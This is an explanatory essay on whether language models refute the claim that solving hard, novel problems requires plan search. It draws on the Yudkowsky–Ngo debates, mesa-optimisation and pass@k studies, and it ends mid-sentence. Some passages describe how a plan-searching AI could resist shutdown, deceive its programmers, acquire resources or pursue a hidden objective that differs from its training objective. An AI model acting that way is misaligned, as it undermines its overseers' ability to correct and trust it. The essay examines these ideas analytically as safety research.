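# Do Language Models Show That Hard Problems Can Be Solved Without Searching for Plans?

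## Plan search, pretraining and the terms of the dispute

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about what a machine must do internally to solve a hard problem that is new to it. One camp, whose best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, holds that solving sufficiently hard, novel problems requires plan search. A machine that searches for plans considers possible actions, predicts where each one leads, and picks an action for its result. Versions of this necessity claim range in strength from a law about every possible problem-solver to a forecast about the first systems that current training methods are likely to produce.

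A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, and developers build much of its ability by training it on text that people wrote. Such models now solve hard problems in programming, mathematics and science, and for years they did so with little sign of coherent goals. Critics count this as evidence against the necessity claim, as the AI researcher Richard Ngo did with GPT-3 in a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what counts as search and on which stage of training gave a model its ability.

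### Plan search and why it matters

Yudkowsky gave a compact description in 2021. A problem of the relevant kind has candidate inputs, a function that turns each input into a result, and another function that scores the result. Solving the problem means finding an input whose result scores high. In symbols, the solver chooses the action a that maximises

U(f(a))

Here a stands for an action or a whole plan. The result function f gives the predicted outcome of carrying out a, and the scoring function U assigns that outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. In a chess program, a is a move, f(a) is the position the program expects some moves later, and U rates that position. Practical programs rarely find the true maximum and instead choose the best candidate they have examined. Plan search requires all of these steps, so a weather model doesn't qualify, because it predicts outcomes but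 doesn't choose between actions.

A system or process is consequentialist, in a sense unrelated to the ethical theory, if it selects actions or plans by their expected outcomes. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, distinguishes this from behaviour that merely resembles it, which it calls pseudoconsequentialist. For example, a rat that has learned a maze repeats the turns that led to food last time. While the maze stays the same, the turns lead to food again without the rat forecasting anything. Yudkowsky uses "search" more loosely than the definition above, since he counts natural selection as an example, and Nate Soares uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense that leaves out the internal steps.

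The claim that hard problems require plan search matters because searching over real-world plans gives a system reasons to acquire resources and resist correction. For almost any scoring function U, plans in which the system has more money and computing power, and stays switched on, tend to score higher than plans in which it does not. Arbital lists resisting shutdown and deceiving the programmers among the strategies that arise by default once a system combines some consequentialism with some grasp of the relevant domain. If hard problems require plan search, a developer cannot build a system that solves them without also giving it these reasons. If they do not, a very capable system without those reasons is at least possible. The inference from search to danger is also uncertain. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019)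 assumes that search is enough to make coherent objectives likely, but states that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

### A delivery route

Suppose a van has to get from a depot to a shop. It can cross the river by bridge or tunnel, take the ring road or the high street, and enter by the front or back gate. These three choices give eight possible plans.

| Crossing | Through town | Gate | Minutes |
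|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | High street | Front | 21 |
| Bridge | High street | Back | 25 |
| Bridge | Ring road | Front | 27 |
| Bridge | Ring road | Back | 25 |
| Tunnel | High street | Front | 27 |
| Tunnel | High street | Back | 31 |
| Tunnel | Ring road | Front | 25 |
| Tunnel | Ring road | Back | 23 |

One program, the searcher, has a map with travel times. For each plan it adds up the minutes, which gives f(a), and scores the plan as minus that total. It then outputs the plan with the highest score, here bridge, high street, front gate. The other program, the mapper, is a neural network trained on solved examples, each pairing an address with the route that had proved fastest. For this shop it outputs the same route without comparing any plans when choosing, so an observer who sees only the routes cannot tell the programs apart.

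Then the bridge closes. Once someone enters the closure on the searcher's map, the searcher rules out the four plans that use the bridge and outputs tunnel, ring road, back gate, which takes 23 minutes. The mapper still sends the van to the bridge. Correcting only its first turn doesn't help much, because the best later choices depend on the first one. The tunnel followed by the usual high street and front gate takes 27 minutes.

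The programs respond differently to the closure only because the solved examples contained no closures. If the examples had included a few hundred days with the bridge shut, and the network had received road closures as part of its input, it could have learned the tunnel route too, and the two programs would agree again. Much of the dispute over language models is therefore about how new a problem was to the model that solved it.

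In *deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, Beren Millidge calls the two approaches direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation works out a response on the spot. Amortised optimisation learns a mapping from problems to solutions, which takes a lot of computation in training but little each time the mapping is used. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a great deal of computing power, whereas a purely amortised player would have to see millions of games. Strong systems often combine the two. Thirty two-way choices already make more than a billion plans, so a sensible program scores only some of them. AlphaGo, the Go program, used a trained network to suggest promising moves and a search to choose among them. Millidge thinks people are similar, acting on autopilot in familiar situations and planning when something new and difficult comes up.

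Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran a version of the road-closure test in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan's street network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Given an origin, a destination and the turns so far, a model predicted the next turn. The predicted turns were nearly always legal, and the models usually found the shortest path without being given a map or a search algorithm. When the researchers forced detours, the models' performance dropped sharply. The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs, and it looked little like Manhattan.

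That looks like the mapper at the closed bridge, but a later study of one of these models, trained on random walks through the streets, weakens the comparison. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) could read off 99.6% of the intersections from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy. They also found a "goal compass", a representation of the destination's direction that favours legal turns leading towards it. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. In their detour test, which forced the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, the model made an illegal turn on 25.6% of rides. They traced these errors to the model losing track of its position on an accurate map. Failure under a detour is thus weak evidence that a network has only memorised routes. The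 compass also fits neither program in the delivery example very well, since favouring turns that point the right way requires no comparison of finished routes.

### What pretraining optimises

Before training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens which actually came next in a large body of mostly human-written text receive high probability. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, the quantity to minimise is

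L(w) = − log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where w stands for the weights and each p is the probability that the network, with those weights, gives to a token given the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token that received a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the sum, and a token that received 0.01 adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. The training algorithm, gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the sum, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this with new text.

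In sampling, software produces text by drawing one token at random according to the network's probabilities, adding it to the sequence and running the network again. Each run, or forward pass, has a fixed number of steps. Millidge argues that this leaves little room for a powerful search inside a single pass, though some commenters on the essay found this too confident. But tokens from earlier passes feed into later ones, so a model that writes out its reasoning has more room to work through alternatives.

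L(w) does not depend on what happens in the world after the text appears. If a training document contains directions to a shop, the network lowers its loss by predicting those directions, whether or not they are correct.

### Optimised and optimising

Gradient descent fits the formula for search, with the weights w in place of the action a and a low loss as the good result. But a system produced by search is not necessarily an optimiser as Hubinger and colleagues define the term. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is their example of something that fails this definition. It keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would do so, but the cap itself does not search. Likewise, training optimised the route mapper's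 weights, but the route mapper runs no search.

The history of training doesn't rule out search either. Hubinger and colleagues compare training with evolution, which selected organisms for reproductive success. Evolution produced plants, whose fixed responses work well in their environment, but it also produced humans, who can plan and often do so for things other than having children. Gradient descent could likewise produce a mesa-optimiser, their term for a network that runs its own search, and that search could have a different objective from the one used in training.

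Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people make a related mistake when they call a language model "just" a next-token predictor. The training objective shaped the network, but it does not describe the computation inside. As an example, he cites a study in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the model represents quantities such as the position in the line as points on helices in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotation. Counting characters is very different from planning, so the example only shows that the training objective does not determine the mechanism. We cannot tell whether a model searches for plans from the fact that it predicts text or that gradient descent optimised it.

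### Base models, post-training and scaffolds

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not trained further. It continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, since its pretraining text contains documents of both kinds. Post-training is any later training. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high score, for example by giving a correct answer or code that passes its tests.

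Reinforcement learning scores a model's outputs by their results, so training favours outputs that achieve high-scoring results. This does not show how the model produces those outputs. Arbital points out that a system trained this way to play the video game Pong may simply repeat moves that won before. But selection by results gives a more direct reason to expect goal-directed behaviour than text prediction does. When a post-trained model solves a hard problem, its success cannot simply be credited to pretraining.

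Many current systems also run in a scaffold, ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for tools such as memory and web browsers, and the code that connects them to the model. In the experiment *PostTrainBench* (2026), a model in a scaffold receives a base model, a target test and ten hours on one specialised processor, and has to post-train the base model to raise its score on the test as far as it can. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5, working in the scaffold Claude Code, post-trained the small base model Gemma-3-4B-PT for a programming test.

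A scaffold can supply a search that the model lacks. In the delivery example, a few lines of code could prompt a model to list the eight routes and estimate the minutes for each. The code would then pick the route with the lowest estimate. Together, the code and the model would choose the plan that maximises U(f(a)), even though the model only answers questions.

Work can also move from the scaffold into the model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that post-training on coding tasks now supplies what scaffolds used to add, including the search over what to try next and recovery from failed steps. In its experiments, explicit search trees and other hand-designed structure helped capable models little and often made them perform worse. This result fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since a badly designed search tree could also do harm. If the hypothesis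 is correct, a model running in a very simple loop may search more than an older model inside an elaborate scaffold, and the absence of search code around a model is weak evidence that the model itself doesn't search.

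## The argument from language models, and what would refute the claim

Ngo gave an early, clear statement of the argument against the necessity claim on 5 September 2021, in a Discord debate with Yudkowsky about AI risk that Soares moderated. Ngo hoped that AI systems could do most of the work of making later systems safe before any of them became able to take over the world. This would require a system that understood the world very well but wasn't inclined to act on it. Ngo expected systems trained mainly to make predictions to lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. Such a system could be significantly more intelligent than people but significantly less agentic, by which Ngo meant that it would have weaker large-scale motivations and be less able to pursue them over long periods.

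Ngo's evidence was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It seemed able to do a range of reasoning tasks "while still not being very agentic". GPT-3 was a base model, so those abilities came from pretraining alone. Ngo said he would have been significantly less optimistic if researchers had found that language models could not reason until they had learned to act in complex environments through reinforcement learning.

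Ngo called GPT-3 only "some evidence", and he thought it supported Yudkowsky on a different question, whether an AI would need separate training for each of many domains. The economist Robin Hanson had argued years earlier that it would. GPT-3 picked up many skills from one kind of training, and its design was simpler than even Yudkowsky had expected such a general system to need. Ngo and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that generality had come easily, but they disagreed about whether agency would come with it.

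### Red cars and blue cars

Yudkowsky answered with an analogy. A system that drives red cars very well can almost drive blue cars, even if it has never driven one, because the patterns that training finds for red cars are very close to those needed for blue ones. A developer can try to build a system that refuses to drive blue cars, but not one that drives red cars skillfully and is unable to drive blue ones. Yudkowsky thinks that proving theorems, chipping handaxes and manipulating people overlap in a similar way, because people use much the same mental equipment for all of them.

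The analogy illustrates his view better than it supports it. Everyone can see that paint makes no difference to driving, whereas the dispute is about whether pursuing goals in the world is equally close to solving intellectual problems. Yudkowsky said that he had had little luck explaining what the tasks share. He argued instead that someone who doesn't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how easily one can exist without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also have the opposite effect, because people who don't know the mechanisms behind human abilities tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that someone who knew nothing about eyes, ears or the brain areas behind them would be too quick to assume that whatever sees also hears. We can't tell from either bias how closely agency and problem-solving are linked.

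Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3's behaviour came from "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns" interacting. A shallow pattern works on a narrow family of cases, so a system needs many of them, while a deep pattern works across very different problems. One deep pattern is dividing a goal into subgoals and finding a way to reach each one, as a mathematician does when proving a lemma on the way to a theorem. Ngo wrote in his summary of the reply that deep patterns "link understanding and agency at a fundamental level". On this view, GPT-3 lacked agency because training had not reached those patterns, and for the same reason more layers and more data alone would probably not turn it into a general intelligence. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to call anything in the dialogue his main argument, because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions.

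The two men agreed on a rough test for shallowness, which is whether the system fails on an example slightly outside its training data. Yudkowsky wanted to illustrate this with a model that can multiply 27 by 18 but cannot find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18 metres, but he admitted that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown these two abilities to be close together. A skill that looks like a collection of separate tricks can turn out to be fairly general, and GPT-3's failures in 2021 could not show how general such skills would eventually become.

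Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the dialogue for a newsletter, described the disagreement in an exchange with Yudkowsky. Shah expected the heuristics in AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they produced the kind of plans that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from many heuristics to a planner. If progress is gradual, each more capable language model that shows no sign of planning is some evidence about the next one, but if there is a sharp change, models from before it provide little evidence about those that come after.

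Another reason Yudkowsky gave for treating GPT-3 as a special case was that nobody could make it stronger by running it at a greater search depth, as DeepMind could with its game-playing program MuZero. He expected that a dangerous system could be made stronger in some similar way. Models that reason at length before answering can now be made stronger by letting them reason for longer, but much of their skill at using that extra reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, so they cannot simply replace GPT-3 in Ngo's argument.

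### Ngo's explanation of human agency

People are the clearest example of a species that is both very good at solving problems and strongly driven by goals. Ngo suggested two causes that don't require a deep link between these traits. The first is the genomic bottleneck. Genes don't carry what parents have learned, so every child has to relearn it or work it out, and this pressure made individuals better at novel tasks. A neural network's weights, by contrast, store what it learned in training, and a developer can copy them. The second cause is the environment, because humans evolved while trying to survive, not while solving mathematics problems. Ngo thought people want to take over the world mainly because it resembles taking over a tribe.

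Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck and the environment had made people more agentic, but denied that they were the whole explanation. He said that removing five reasons for something to go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain.

Ngo later added an argument about culture in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Chimpanzees evolved with almost no culture that accumulated across generations, so evolution selected them only weakly for developing technology. That selection became much stronger once culture began to accumulate. AI systems learn from human culture, including a huge amount of language, from the start of training, so Ngo did not expect later systems to make large gains from a similar shift.

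If Ngo is right, people are driven by goals for reasons that have little to do with solving hard problems, so the human case supports the necessity claim less than it first appears to. But his explanation doesn't show that anything can solve such problems without searching for plans, and to show that he needed an example that had not evolved. When Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 was built very differently from the way natural selection built humans, Ngo agreed and said that this was one of his reasons for expecting AI to be less agentic.

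### The argument in steps

Ngo put his point informally. Written out in full, the argument needs more than he said:

1. A system can solve sufficiently hard, novel problems only by plan search.
2. A system that uses plan search will show it by pursuing goals coherently.
3. Language models solve problems that are hard and novel enough for the claim to apply.
4. Language models show little sign of coherent goals.
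5. Therefore, from 2 and 4, language models do not use plan search.
6. Therefore, from 3 and 5, the claim in 1 is false.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the necessity claim has to reject another premise. In his reply about shallow patterns, Yudkowsky rejects the premise that the problems were hard and novel enough. On this view, GPT-3 did many different easy things, and its lack of goals is no evidence about systems that do hard things.

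The premise that a system that searches for plans will show coherent goals is also doubtful. The route searcher in the delivery example compares eight plans for whatever address someone enters, and then stops. It fits the definition of plan search exactly, yet it has no lasting goal that an observer could detect. A language model could be similar, searching for a good answer to each request without having any goal between requests. Ngo observed that GPT-3 lacked agency, but he did not look inside it for search. To conclude from his observation that GPT-3 does not search for plans, critics need either this premise or direct evidence about the computation.

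### Three versions of the claim

How much a counterexample matters also depends on how strong a claim it is meant to refute. People on both sides often switch between three versions of the claim.

| Version | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | No system of any design can solve sufficiently hard, novel problems without plan search. | One confirmed case of a system that does. |
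| Default | Once problems are hard enough, machine learning finds plan search before it finds any other way to solve them, unless developers work to prevent it. | Ordinary training produces systems that solve such problems with no search in the model or its scaffold, before it produces systems that search. |
| Correlation | Systems that solve harder and longer problems tend to search or pursue goals more. | Across many systems, ability on such problems rises and search and goal pursuit do not. |

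Yudkowsky does not hold the impossibility version of the claim. When Ngo asked whether his model ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone, he replied that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He said that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. A commenter on *Another argument against maximizer-centric alignment* comes closer to the impossibility version, suspecting it may be provable that any generally intelligent agent acting on the world must be the kind of system that AI-risk arguments describe. The commenter adds that critics who point to current models miss the point. But a claim about every possible system also covers existing ones, so current models would be relevant if they solved hard enough problems without search.

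The default version is much closer to what Yudkowsky said. He told Ngo that much of his concern was about "what happens first" rather than what is possible in principle. Hard problems contain many subproblems. Training could find a separate solution to each, or one set of patterns that fit together and work on all of them. Yudkowsky expects it to reach the shared patterns first, because "lots of search orderings will stumble across something like that". "Search orderings" here means the different orders in which a training method might come across possible solutions. Shah gave a similar reason in his summary. He wrote that forecasting consequences and looking for ways around obstacles is the simplest way to produce plans with a large impact, so developers will build systems that work this way first. Yudkowsky corrected several other parts of the summary but did not object to this one.

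He also accepted that the default has exceptions. He thought formal theorem-proving might go well beyond human level without agency, and that developers might be able to avert the default elsewhere if they did the work before easier methods led to disaster. Unlike the impossibility version, the default version allows for a safe design, but it implies that developers will not get one by accident and may have little time to look for it.

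A claim about what comes first can be wrong because something else comes earlier. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed an example later in 2021. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had concentrated on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to improve it further. Deep learning then produced powerful capabilities without it, largely by using more computing power. Yudkowsky said his argument had been correct about self-improvement, but other things were also true and happened first. Ngo suggested the same could happen to Yudkowsky's argument about consequentialism. Yudkowsky agreed that AI might bring another surprise, but compared counting on one particular helpful surprise to expecting to win the lottery. That is a fair warning against relying on Ngo's hope, but it doesn't give us a reason to be confident in the default version, because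 a surprise of any kind could make a forecast about order wrong.

Early in the first dialogue, Yudkowsky said that his model would be contradicted, at least for the kinds of intelligence that current research is likely to discover, if problems he took to be about searching for high-scoring inputs "were in fact not about search problems like that". Testing this requires saying in advance which problems are hard enough, then checking both the language model and its scaffold for search. He also suspected that scaling alone would not turn a base model into a general intelligence, so if it had, that would have counted heavily against his expectations. The strongest current systems don't test this, because they have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. Their success is compatible with the default version if reinforcement learning is how training reached the deeper patterns.

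The correlation version is the hardest to refute, since one exception does not disprove a tendency. Its name comes from a 2023 essay by Soares, who makes a stronger claim in the text than in the title, saying that success at long tasks without wanting would be at least extremely surprising. Testing the correlation means comparing many systems, preferably including some with similar abilities but different amounts of reinforcement learning, so that we don't mistake an effect of the training method for an effect of ability.

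### How much one observation should count

Evidence can weaken a claim without refuting it, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Let H be the default version of the necessity claim, and let E be the observation that a language model reasons fairly well with little sign of coherent goals. The probability of H after observing E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

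The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose someone gives H a probability of 0.7 before seeing any language models. They think E has a probability of 0.3 if H is true and 0.8 if H is false. Then

P(H | E) = (0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.21 / 0.45 ≈ 0.47

The claim has gone from fairly likely to slightly less likely than not. The impossibility version is easier to refute. It assigns zero probability to a system solving a sufficiently hard problem without search, so if E were a confirmed case of this, that version's probability would fall to zero, whatever it was at the start.

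Yudkowsky's reply about shallow patterns raises the 0.3, the probability of E if H is true. If GPT-3's tasks never required deep patterns, then someone who believes H should have expected a model like GPT-3 to have few goals. The next table shows how the result changes as that probability rises, with the prior still at 0.7 and the probability of E if H is false still at 0.8. The last column gives the result if researchers had instead found a language model that could reason only after acquiring coherent goals.

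| P(E if H is true) | P(H) after E | P(H) after the opposite of E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At 0.8 the reply succeeds completely and the observation has no effect, but the opposite observation would have had no effect either. The probabilities of E and its opposite must add up to one, so a defender who says that GPT-3 was just what the claim predicted cannot also say that strongly goal-directed language models would have confirmed it. If models had needed to learn to act before they could reason, as in the alternative history Ngo described, such a defender could not have counted that as evidence for the claim.

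Similar observations can add up. If a second model gave independent evidence as strong as that in the first row, the probability would fall again, from 0.47 to about 0.25. Successive language models have similar designs and training data, so a second one provides weaker evidence than this, though the evidence is stronger if the model solves problems that defenders of the claim had said were out of reach.

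Yudkowsky accepted that GPT-3 should change his view a little. In a later session, he and Ngo discussed how far its abilities favoured the views of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI to progress more smoothly. Yudkowsky called the abilities "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", which he considered close to Christiano's. He counted them as evidence because Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had made something like an advance prediction, but they did not convince him that a much larger GPT would match a human. The 0.3 in the example also has to be settled in advance, because it stands for what the claim implied before anyone saw GPT-3. Once the result is known, it is easy to find reasons for having expected it, and much of the later argument was about who had predicted what.

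### The dispute over advance predictions

Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions from expected utility theory, which describes an agent as weighing the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to assign values to outcomes and likelihoods to possible futures, and to combine the two when it divides limited resources between competing plans. This is close to the default version, and researchers could in principle check it by looking inside a model. But Ngo had asked for predictions that had already come true. Yudkowsky answered that the theory's correct predictions look like common sense, for example that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. He added that we have only two major examples of general optimisers to learn from,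 natural selection and humans.

In a public follow-up, Yudkowsky said that Ngo was wrong to judge his idea of consequentialism by its advance predictions. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity to find Neptune, he argued, but nobody expects to find a planet with probability theory or calculus. He said these are tools for organising what we know, and the proper question is whether a particular part of the world fits them. Ngo replied that he could not examine the idea in Yudkowsky's head, so he relied on advance predictions to tell "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors".

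Yudkowsky's comparison works for the formula U(f(a)), which is a way of describing choices and needs no experimental support. It doesn't work for the necessity claim, because whether gradient descent tends to produce systems that fit the formula is an empirical question, so Ngo was right to ask for evidence.

Ngo and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a test on which they disagreed. Ngo suggested giving a person at the 10th percentile of intelligence an economics textbook for a month and comparing their answers with GPT-3's. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from a textbook, and that for a fair comparison the person should read a thousand online arguments about inflation and learn to imitate them. Ngo then imagined a later GPT that could hold its own in a debate with a professor of economics. Yudkowsky said a system could do this by repeating points from the internet, without being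 able to do science, and asked whether its good points would be new to every economist on Earth. Ngo thought this would be very hard to verify, and he wasn't sure most professors could make such points. He also noted that because Yudkowsky distrusted peer review, Yudkowsky's model did not rule out narrow systems producing well-reviewed papers.

The session produced one fairly definite forecast. Yudkowsky suspected that a system trained by gradient descent would stay below the level of a "village idiot" at science if it didn't have much general intelligence, and Ngo called this a strong prediction. Language models have since passed that level by a wide margin. Anyone who still accepts the forecast must therefore say that these models have a good deal of general intelligence, which makes it harder to dismiss them as collections of shallow patterns.

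Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, wrote that five years of progress in language modelling had given significant evidence that training AI to imitate human thought could be economically competitive when AI transforms the economy. He put the chance of this at roughly even. He could not tell whether Yudkowsky should lose credit for this, though he suspected so. He also wished that Yudkowsky would say more about what he expected next.

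In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, the pessimists Soares and Bensinger (2022) objected in turn to critics who announce that a theory has failed without first asking its supporters what it predicts. Soares had been inviting critics to ask him in advance since 2015, but few had. For example, Soares and Bensinger said they too would have expected GPT-3 to give acceptable answers to simple ethical word problems, because they had never thought this was the hard part of alignment. They also conceded that staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been slow to see how far deep learning might go. Soares recalled giving it a 10 to 40% chance of going all the way to general AI as late as January 2015.

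Asking first is a good rule, since critics often attack a prediction that nobody made. But Soares and Bensinger published their GPT-3 example after GPT-3's abilities were well known, so readers have to take their word for what they would have said beforehand. An invitation to ask is also less useful than a public list of forecasts, because the critic has to guess which results will matter.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made the complaint more harshly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, accusing Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". They were mainly criticizing the claim that AI systems will have alien motives, but the charge would also apply to the claim about plan search. One reader replied that a logical argument can establish a risk before any system displays it. Logic can establish that a system that searches for plans has a reason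 to acquire resources, because this follows from the structure of planning, but logic alone cannot establish that training by gradient descent will produce plan search in the first place.

In a comment on Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), Christiano asked for an example of a task that AI systems would not be able to do before they wanted things, and added, "At what point would you update, if ever?" He expected an answer like going to the moon, and feared that Soares would still be writing such essays after AI had made research ten times faster. Another commenter answered with a test that Soares had proposed elsewhere. The test is to train a model only on data up to 1990, ask it what a superintelligent machine should do, and see whether it comes up with ideas that alignment researchers had later, such as that the machine should work out what people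 would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

In this test, researchers choose an insight in advance, remove all discussion of it so that the model has nothing to copy, and see whether the model can still reach it. Soares, who had proposed the test in a discussion of value alignment, said it tested the relevant ability only tangentially. The commenter was more confident and thought it a fairly good test of a model's ability to plan. Passing would show that a model can have a deep and novel idea, which would answer the charge of shallowness. To refute the default version, researchers would also have to show that the model reached the idea without plan search, and that its developers had done nothing special to prevent such search.

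## What models can solve from pretraining alone

Ngo's example, GPT-3, was a base model, but the strongest models today have also had a great deal of reinforcement learning. That later training may have created their ability to solve hard problems, or it may mostly have made an ability that came from pretraining more reliable. Since 2025, many researchers have tried to find out which is closer to the truth, usually by testing a base model and a reinforcement-trained version of it on the same problems.

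The reinforcement learning in these studies uses problems with answers that software can check. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the most common algorithm, samples several answers to a problem and gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

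### Pass@k

A base model may fail a problem on most attempts and still solve it now and then. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample has a probability p of being correct, the chance of at least one success in k samples is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each sample, the chance that at least one of 256 samples is correct is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, so the problem will usually count as solved.

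| Chance per sample | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 1% | 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 81% | about 100% |
| 60% | 60% | about 100% | about 100% |

Pass@k at large k measures whether a model can solve a problem at all, but not how reliably. At k = 256, a model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt scores almost the same as one with a 60% chance.

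Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples for each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With four samples, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs and three of them miss the correct answer, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5. Averaging over all the problems gives the benchmark score.

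### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, at values of k up to 1,024. For mathematics they used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, and the reinforcement learning started directly from the base model. The six benchmarks ranged from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, to AIME24, the 30 problems from a selective American competition in 2024. The prompts contained no example solutions.

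The reinforcement-trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. On one benchmark, Minerva, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it at several stages on competition problems that were not in its reinforcement learning data:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
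|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On AIME24, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its reinforcement-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

Some of these successes could be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and 256 guesses have a 23% chance of including the answer. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly, and in five of the six clear cases, at least one correct answer came from valid reasoning. The same was true for 24 of 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems.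 These samples are small, but they make it unlikely that guessing explains most of the result.

The paper goes further and concludes that the reasoning of the reinforcement-trained models already exists in the base models. The evidence for this is weaker. In one test, the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the test used only two AIME problems. Base models also did not always score higher at large k. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly above the base model at pass@256. A safer conclusion is that the two kinds of model can solve roughly the same problems. The paper's coding and visual tests started from models that already had some post-training, so they provide little evidence about pretraining.

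### A checker turns sampling into search

Suppose a scaffold samples 256 answers from a base model, tests each one and keeps an answer that passes. If the task is to write code, a candidate a is a piece of code, f(a) is what happens when the scaffold runs it, and U is 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The scaffold is searching in the sense of U(f(a)), but over answers instead of actions in the world. The base model alone scored 10.2%. The 69.1% in the table is the score for a base model combined with a search and a perfect checker, so critics of the necessity claim can't cite it as problem-solving without search.

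However, the base model contributes much more to a solution than the checker does. The checker can only choose among the attempts the model has written, and a correct attempt would be just as correct if nobody had checked it. Choosing one answer out of a hundred takes about seven yes-or-no decisions, whereas writing a correct solution a thousand tokens long takes many more.

So the rare success is still some evidence for the critics, but it is evidence about a model that usually fails.

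### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) found a way to get better answers from a base model without further training or a checker. A base model gives every possible text x a probability p(x). Their method aims to sample texts in proportion to p(x) raised to a power α, which makes likely texts more likely relative to unlikely ones. They used α = 4, so a text twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

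This differs from the common practice of sampling at a low temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. In a simplified version of the paper's example, opening A leads to one text with probability 0.4, and opening B leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it picks B 69% of the time. Sharpening whole texts weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2², so it picks A 57% of the time, because A leads to the most likely text.

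No computer can list every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate the sharpened distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, an old method from statistical physics:

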